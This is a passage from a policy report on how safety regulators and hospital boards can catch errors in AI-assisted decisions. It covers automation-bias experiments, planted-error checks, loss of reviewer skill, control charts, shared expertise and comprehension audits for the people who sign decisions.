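People who can see how a model works do not necessarily notice when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed in 2021 that people estimating apartment prices could predict the output of a simple, visible model better than that of an opaque one. But they were worse at correcting the visible model's large mistakes, apparently because the extra detail distracted them from an unusual feature of the apartment.

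In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants could see how much importance the AI gave to each characteristic and how it had graded each applicant on gender and nationality, but they still followed the biased AI as often as the fair one. In interviews afterwards, participants said they saw their role as representing their employer, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the software.

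Simple models may help auditors more than front-line reviewers. Outsiders with time to study Chicago's restaurant score found that it depended heavily on which inspector had made the previous visit. An official with a list of restaurants to visit that morning would have had little reason to examine how the score worked.

### Remedies that experimenters have tried

If reviewers record their own judgement before they see the advice, the advice cannot influence that judgement. Jain and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which this kind of measure reduced over-reliance. The experiment also tested making people wait for the advice or ask for it. As a group, these measures reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

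Deciding first also gives up most of the time the tool saves. Suppose a review takes 4 hours by hand, 1 hour if the reviewer starts from the tool's answer, and 4.5 hours if the reviewer decides first and then compares. If reviewers decide first on a random fifth of files and start from the tool's answer on the rest, the average is 1.7 hours. The agency keeps more than three-quarters of the saving and learns how often the tool changes people's minds, but the other four-fifths of files get no protection.

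*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested questions meant to make people examine AI-written plans and drafts, some of which contained planted errors. People asked about assumptions were least likely to miss errors. Those asked "what if" questions missed them most often, more than people asked no questions. The differences were statistically significant but small. A regulator that adds a question to its review form should test it, because even a plausible question may lead reviewers to miss more errors.

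In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested warnings on 72 doctors trained in AI. The doctors were given six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. Some also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

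This is a useful gain for something that takes seconds to read. The gain may be smaller in practice, because the researchers planted the errors. Three other models may easily spot a planted error but share the mistakes ChatGPT makes by itself, as the earlier results on correlated errors suggest. A green light on a shared mistake could make doctors more confident in it.

**Sending people only the uncertain cases.** DeepMind's fact-checking AI was right about 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of its human raters. DeepMind ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often the runs agreed. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Letting people decide those sentences and the AI decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or 91.3% when the people also saw search results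 and quotations.

With this method, people had to judge only 15% of the sentences. But nobody would have checked the remaining 1,638, and the AI was wrong about roughly 125 of them. A safety regulator should therefore use this method only for routine checks.

The 44 doctors scored 14 points lower when given flawed advice, despite 20 hours of training. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the training may have helped without being enough. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors gain more from language models if they also learn about AI. However, using good advice and rejecting bad advice are different skills, and a course could improve one without the other.

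Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students in a simulated flight task made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. It matters what people are accountable for. If an agency tracks how many files each reviewer closes but not how many errors they miss, reviewers have a reason to accept the tool's answer.

Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags to keep screeners alert and measure what they miss. A regulator could similarly plant errors in an AI tool's output during live work, if a second person removes every planted error before anyone makes a decision. If one output in 50 were altered, the extra checking would take about 2% of reviewers' time. The planted errors should include deletions, because in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), all seven errors that no AI system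 caught were omissions.

### Loss of skill

All these remedies depend on reviewers who can still do the work themselves. The best-known evidence that AI can erode this skill comes from colonoscopy, and Medical Economics describes the effect as documented. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In the three months before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, the rate in colonoscopies they performed without AI was 22.4%.

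The six-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance, as the 95% interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. But the study was observational. It compared two periods at the same centres and included no centres without AI, so something else that changed between the periods could have caused the drop. For example, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. If the doctors did get worse, the study cannot show whether they had lost an ability or just a habit of searching carefully, which might come back quickly.

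Safety reviewers do a very different job. A doctor performing a colonoscopy searches moving images for a familiar target, several times a day, with software that immediately marks suspicious spots. A nuclear reviewer might examine a few fire analyses a year and discuss them with colleagues. The reviewer's skill could fade more slowly because it rests on engineering knowledge, or faster because the reviewer gets so little practice. The doctors in Poland were also experienced before they began using AI. A reviewer who starts work with an AI assistant may never build the skill, and comparing the same people before and after AI was introduced could not reveal this.

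A regulator could test whether using AI weakens its reviewers' own ability to find errors by having them all assess a few files without AI every six months, with errors deliberately inserted in the files. If it first introduces the tool in a randomly chosen half of its teams, it can compare how performance changes in the two halves. This would address the main weakness of the colonoscopy study and take each reviewer a few days a year.

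### How far the experiments apply to regulators

None of the trials described here tested safety regulators on their own work. The doctors had a little over 12 minutes per case, and the mammogram readers saw one image after another. A licensing reviewer may have weeks, can telephone the operator and knows that a manager will read the result, which should make it easier to catch wrong advice. But a reviewer with a deadline and a backlog may give the same output less attention than a trial participant who has little else to do for an hour.

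Wrong advice was also far more common than in most real tools. Half of the recommendations in the flawed group of the 44-doctor trial were deliberately wrong, as were 30% of the later suggestions in the mammogram experiment. If a tool were wrong 2% of the time, a loss of 28 points on each wrong case would lower the average score by only about half a point. But the loss on each wrong case could well be larger, because ten correct suggestions were enough to establish trust among radiologists, and someone who has seen 500 correct answers from a licensing tool has more reason to trust the next one.

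Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. Researchers choose clear errors so that they can score the answers, whereas a language model may make errors that experts need time to recognise, such as confusing a safety limit with an operating range. The court trial avoided this problem by using real files and the tool's own mistakes.

A regulator could run its own trial on closed files. Suppose reviewers working alone catch 60% of serious errors, and the regulator wants to know whether a tool that overlooks those errors would lower the rate to 45%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, it would need about 170 judgements with the tool and 170 without, or 17 files for each of 20 reviewers. In practice it would need somewhat more, because one person's judgements tend to be similar. A small regulator may not have 20 reviewers in the same field, but several regulators could share a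 set of files and pool their results.

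## How much skill regulators and boards have, and what raises it

Someone has to design trials like these, and a board needs some understanding of chance variation to interpret the results. Researchers have studied this skill most closely in English hospitals, by counting what board papers contain. Better charts changed some decisions in experiments, but the main studies of training counted charts rather than the questions board members asked. The evidence on safety regulators consists mostly of plans and managers' opinions.

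### What hospital boards see

Suppose reviewers find an average of four errors a month in an AI tool's output. If the errors are unrelated, chance alone would produce seven or more in about one month in nine, and about three years in four would include at least one such month. A board that sees the count rise to seven may still demand an explanation.

A control chart helps a board see this. It shows the average and a line on either side, usually three standard deviations away. For counts like these, the standard deviation is about the square root of the average, so here it is about 2, which puts the upper line at 10 and the lower one at zero. Seven errors fall between the lines, so there is little reason to look for a special cause, though eleven would be worth investigating.

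*Considering Chance in Quality and Safety Performance Measures* (Schmidtke, Poots and colleagues, 2017) examined how often English hospital boards got this kind of help. The researchers chose 30 of the 163 acute hospital trusts at random and downloaded one board paper from each, dated between May 2013 and April 2014. Because the papers were public, the sample did not depend on boards' willingness to answer a survey.

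The median paper was 148 pages long. The 30 papers contained 589 charts about quality and safety, and 88 of them (15%) indicated the role of chance. Thirteen papers had no chart that did this. The study's abstract gives 6% because its total includes finance and other charts, which the researchers did not check for this feature.

Even among the control charts, only 6 of 72 stated how far the lines were from the average. The median paper had 16 quality and safety charts. If each covered 12 months and the data followed a bell curve, about nine points per paper would fall outside lines set at two standard deviations by chance alone, compared with one point in every two papers for lines at three standard deviations. A board that does not know which lines a chart uses cannot tell how many false alarms to expect.

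The study assessed board papers, so it did not directly measure board members' skill. Some trusts may have shown better charts to a specialist committee, and a board member with a good grasp of statistics could have asked about the role of chance without a chart.

Boards may also lack a comparison with other organisations. Duckett's *What information should a hospital board receive about hospital quality?* describes a 2012 survey in the Australian state of Victoria in which virtually all respondents rated their own service's care as typical or better. Duckett calls this mathematically impossible. The ratings could be accurate if most services were about equally good, but more likely the boards of the worse services did not know their care was worse.

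Some boards receive the same kinds of information their predecessors did. *Understanding corporate governance of healthcare quality* compares eight Australian public hospitals. The chief executive of one admitted to "just presenting what has historically been presented" and said nobody had discussed what else the board might want to see.

### What training and better charts changed

England's health service began a training programme called Making Data Count in 2017, with sessions of about 90 minutes for board members and longer ones for analysts. *Retrospective evaluation of an intervention based on training sessions* (Kudrna, Bird and colleagues, 2022) compared ten hospitals that took the training with ten similar ones that had not. Control charts rose from 7% to 21% of all charts in the trained hospitals' board papers, and from 0.6% to 1.2% in the others, though three of the ten trained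 hospitals made no progress. The trained hospitals had chosen to take part and already used more control charts, so they may have been keener to change.

A randomised trial avoided this problem, but its result was unclear. Schmidtke, Kudrna and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster randomised evaluation of a training intervention*, report that the programme invited 75 hospitals that were not thought to be using the method, and 16 agreed to take part. Half were assigned to get the training straight away and half to wait, and one hospital dropped out.

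The share of quality and safety charts that were control charts, or small icons summarising them, rose by 30 percentage points in the trained hospitals and by 29 points in the hospitals still waiting for training. After adjustment for each group's starting share, the trained hospitals were 9 points ahead, but the 95% interval ran from 34 points behind to 52 points ahead. The training may therefore have had a large effect that the trial was too small to detect.

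The waiting hospitals probably learned from other hospitals. Three of the eight used the programme's icons, which they could have copied from other hospitals' published papers. If so, publishing good board papers may be a cheap way to improve bad ones elsewhere, and regulators that publish theirs could try it.

All 33 trainees who filled in a feedback form expected the training to improve their hospital's performance, which shows that they liked it but doesn't show that it worked. The researchers found 131 text boxes that analysts had added to explain charts. Only about a quarter of them gave a reason for the variation, and about a quarter suggested what to do.

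In *A randomised controlled trial of league tables and control charts* (2004), Marshall, Mohammed and Rouse showed board members death rates for several health-service providers and asked which they would investigate. Some members saw league tables. Others saw funnel charts, which are control charts for comparing organisations, with wider limits for those that treat fewer patients. Across three sets of data, members shown league tables wanted to investigate an average of 0.9, 4.5 and 1.6 providers, compared with 0.5, 1.0 and 0.2 for those shown funnel charts. Funnel charts would save money and effort if the extra investigations were responses to chance variation, which is likely because a league table always puts someone at the bottom.

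Schmidtke, Watson and Vlaev (2017), in *The Use of Control Charts by Laypeople and Hospital Decision-Makers*, tested 47 senior staff at one English trust, most of them senior doctors. Of those whose charts had control lines, 63% could tell whether any month was unusual, compared with 4% of those whose charts had none. Most of the second group sensibly said they could not tell.

When asked whether they would order an investigation, 68% of staff with control lines made the choice that the statistics supported, compared with 39% of those without. The researchers report that a gap this large would arise by chance less than 0.1% of the time. But with only 24 and 23 people in the two groups, the percentages imply about 8%, so the effect on decisions is less certain than the effect on spotting a signal.

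The same researchers gave similar charts to 170 university students. Control lines again helped them spot unusual months (64% compared with 13%) but made no significant difference to whether they correctly decided when to investigate (56% compared with 48%). Newcomers may therefore need more help deciding how to respond to a signal than spotting it.

Control charts have also reduced harm to patients, according to two trials that Schmidtke and Kudrna's team cite, one on hospital infections and one on surgery. In both, an outside organisation made the charts. The surgical trial, in France, also gave teams logbooks and three days of training, and encouraged them to meet regularly to discuss the results. These measures may have contributed as much to the benefits as the charts did.

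### What is known about regulators' skills

Researchers who survey public bodies more often ask managers about skills than test staff. In autumn 2023, 70% of the 87 government bodies that replied to a survey by Britain's National Audit Office described skills as a barrier to adopting AI. Managers who know which posts they cannot fill may still be unaware of what their reviewers fail to notice.

The more recent Australian and Dutch audits described earlier counted policies, registers and risk assessments. These matter, but a regulator could have all three and still employ nobody who would question the valve estimate's assumption about the other safeguards. A better survey would give reviewers a short analysis with planted errors and report how many they found.

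The NRC's *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, by Flanders, then the agency's chief AI officer, commits the agency to basic and advanced AI training, practical workshops and a longer-term plan for developing skills. It is less specific about people than about data, and does not state how many staff will take the training or how the agency will test what they learned.

The NRC plans to set rules for validating data, monitor data quality with automatic alerts and enforce labelling standards. It also plans to keep a central repository and appoint data stewards, each responsible for particular data sets. A steward for valve tests could have asked each operator what it counted as a failure before anyone calculated a rate.

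Under the plan, performance measures for productivity, workforce, data and other areas will come later. If the workforce measure is the number of people trained, it will have the same weakness as the hospital feedback forms.

Flanders and Sall (2025) report in *NRC's AI Journey* that the agency also published curated data sets in 2025 and planned to expand them. Outside researchers could use such data to build tests, which would help a regulator with few specialists of its own.

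### Ways to organise expertise

Suppose a small regulator needs about 300 hours a year from someone who understands language models, a fifth of a full-time post. It could hire one person and fill the rest of the job with other work, but nobody could check that person's judgement, as happened with the FAA's single TARAM expert. Ten such regulators could share the cost of two full-time specialists, who could check each other's judgement.

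| Arrangement | Cost | Independence | Speed | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house specialists | Permanent salaries | Weak if they chose or built the tool | Often the same day | The FAA case shows the danger of having only one |
| Pool shared between regulators | Split between members | Good, if no member can steer its findings | Slower when several members need help at once | Little so far |
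| Outside technical support organisation | Contract or public grant | Good, if it does not also advise the firms concerned | Days for a question, months for a study | Charts made by outsiders helped hospitals, but other help came with them |
| Standing expert committee | Members' fees and a small staff | Strong, if it publishes its own advice | Depends on its calendar | Hard to separate from the rest of the review |
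| Independent peer review | A fee or staff time for each case | Depends on who picks the reviewer | Usually weeks | Opposing experts helped the High Court to find Horizon's faults |

In *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* (2022), researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, proposed a hub where British regulators could pool expertise. Nuclear regulators are now trying something similar across borders. NEA's *Advancing regulatory readiness through AIxpertise project* (2026) describes a January workshop at which 67 people from 45 organisations in 16 countries worked on a programme of shared data, benchmarks for algorithms and practical training.

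Shared benchmarks would spare each regulator the expense of writing its own tests, for example of a tool that reads event reports. But industry also takes part in the project, so regulators would need to keep some test cases to themselves.

A specialist who splits their time between regulators, such as those for medicines and nuclear reactors, will also know less about each one's work, so each regulator's own reviewer has to supply that knowledge.

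Countries differ on whether technical experts should work inside the regulator. Germany's GRS is a separate organisation that gives technical support to the authorities. France had a similar body, IRSN, but merged it with the regulator in January 2025 to form ASNR. Experts inside the regulator can answer faster, but they may need to criticise a colleague's decision.

The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards is a standing committee of outside experts, established by law, that advises the commissioners directly. This gives its members a status that Second Sight lacked at the Post Office. However, the NRC now restricts the committee to novel or noteworthy issues, so it may never look at a tool that staff use for routine work. The committee could usefully review the tool once, without reviewing every application on which staff use it.

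Peer review suits decisions that are rare and important, because the regulator pays only when it needs a review. The main weakness is that whoever commissions the review may choose a sympathetic reviewer or ask a narrow question. An audit committee could commission the review instead of the team that wants the tool approved.

### Comprehension audits

All these arrangements bring in people who understand the software. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) proposes checking whether the people responsible for a piece of work understand it themselves. The proposal is for companies that develop advanced AI, where AI now writes most of the code.

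One worry is that human review is becoming thinner. In June 2026, reviewers in open-source AI projects made 36% as many comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code as they had made per thousand lines of all code in early 2024. For other code, the figure was 46%. Over the same period, the amount of code the median regular contributor produced almost tripled, so reviewers may be working as hard as before but spreading their attention over far more code.

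In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a system change. They study it, then call in the people responsible at short notice for a meeting of about 90 minutes. The meeting resembles a doctoral thesis defense. Participants can use software to find and display their work but must explain it without AI.

For each important aspect of the work, at least one person must be able to answer the auditors' questions. The auditors expect the team to thoroughly understand the design, how the software behaves and why the team made its choices. They also expect the team to know the results well, but nobody has to explain the inner workings of a neural network beyond what the field knows. Work that fails cannot go into use until the team has fixed the gap, and repeated failures bring wider restrictions.

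Auditors can check a random sample of the work rather than all of it. If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, nine randomly chosen audits have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. If a tenth would fail, auditors need 22 audits for the same chance. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time (45 hours per audit) and 150 hours of the company's staff time.

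Nobody has tried the method yet, and a pilot that found no gaps might be hard to interpret, because either the staff understood their work or the audit was too easy. Auditors could find out which by including a few people who had deliberately not studied the work. Staff who understand their work can also still make errors of scientific judgement, which the proposed marking scheme does not count as failures.

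Safety regulators already require people in the industries they oversee to be qualified. Reactor operators must pass the NRC's licensing examinations, pilots must meet the FAA's certification standards, and European law requires a qualified person at each medicines manufacturer. None of these rules tests whether a regulatory official understands the AI-assisted analysis behind a decision.

### A version for the person who signs

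A regulator could adapt the audit for people who sign safety decisions. An auditor would pick a signed decision that software contributed to and meet the signer within a few days. In the valve case, the meeting might cover the following.

| Depth | What the signer should be able to explain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | The decision and what would reverse it | The estimate is 2 accidents per million plant-years, but it would be 20 if the other safeguards fail one time in ten |
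| Familiar | The data and how well anyone tested them | Operators counted the failures, and four failures are too few for a precise rate |
| Not required | The internal workings of a language model | How the model chose the wording of its summary |

The AI companies' version lets a team answer together. Because only one person signs, the signer should have to answer the first row alone, but could bring the technical reviewer to explain the data. For a board that votes, it might be enough if one member can answer each question, provided it is not always the same member.

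The penalty for failing an audit also needs to change. Pausing a new software release usually does little harm, but pausing a safety order could leave a dangerous aircraft flying. A failed audit should therefore suspend decisions that permit something, such as leaving the valve in place for ten years, while orders that protect people stay in force during the review.

If a regulator made 40 such decisions a year and four were signed by people who could not explain them, auditing 17 at random would give a 90% chance of finding at least one of the four. At 45 hours per audit, this would take about 770 hours, or half of one auditor's year. A small regulator could audit fewer by concentrating on decisions close to a threshold, or borrow an auditor from a shared pool.

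Signers could reasonably object that such audits blame them for tools they did not choose. Bodkin and colleagues want a rule against punishing people for what an audit reveals, and regulators should adopt it too. If several signers cannot say where the data came from, the problem is probably the papers they receive, and the remedy is to state the data's origin in every paper.

Signers may also prepare stock answers. Auditors can counter these with follow-up questions specific to the case, such as what the signer would do if two more plants reported sticking valves.

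### Can a non-specialist challenge a model?

Some people doubt that a board member without technical training can scrutinize AI software meaningfully. US bank supervisors hold a similar view, since they count expertise among the three conditions for effective challenge. Such a member can ask whether the valve model treats failures as independent, but may not know whether "yes, as is standard practice" is a good answer or a worrying one.

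The opposite view is that simple questions often expose weak work. *From embracing to managing risks*, which draws on observation of English hospital boards' quality committees, gives examples. Non-executives at one hospital questioned the value of data on serious incidents that had happened many months earlier. They also asked how the hospital would achieve and measure the improvements that managers promised. Neither question required medical or statistical training. Non-executives also visited wards and compared what staff told them with the reports.

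Both views are partly right, because a question about a model can have one part that anyone can judge and another that requires an expert.

| Question | What a non-specialist can judge | What takes expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose: which decision does this output support? | Whether the paper uses it for a different decision | Whether the method suits the purpose |
| Data: who supplied the figures? | Whether the supplier has a stake and whether anyone else checked | Whether a valve that opens on the second try has failed |
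| Error: how often was the tool wrong when staff tested it? | Whether there was a test and whether the paper gives the misses | Whether the test cases resemble real ones |
| Alternatives: what would we decide without it? | Whether staff compared it with anything simpler | Whether the comparison was fair |

An invented example shows what a board can catch using the middle column. Suppose 10 of 100 papers rest on weak analysis. The board asks each author for test results, but six of the weak papers and nine of the sound ones have none. The board sends back those 15 papers and so catches six of the ten weak ones, which is a good result for one plain question. The other four weak papers come with results from a badly designed test, and a non-specialist can't tell them from the sound ones.

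Regulators and boards are more likely to catch weak work if they ask for something it is likely to lack, such as a record, a number or the name of someone who disagreed. Asking whether the author has confidence in the model would not help, because every author would say yes.

The format of a paper also affects what a non-specialist can judge, as control lines did for the senior hospital staff. The valve paper could show the range from 0.5 to 5 accidents per million plant-years beside the threshold of ten, followed by the result if the other safeguards are less reliable than assumed. Any board member could then see that the decision depends on the safeguards and ask what evidence supports their assumed reliability.

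Judging the evidence still takes an expert, and the board should hear from at least one who did not write the analysis. An outside adviser, like those ONR's audit committee can already bring in, should read the full analysis and tell the board whether staff answered its questions adequately. Few boards could afford this for every paper, but they could reserve it for those where a plausible change to one assumption would reverse the decision, as it would for the valve.
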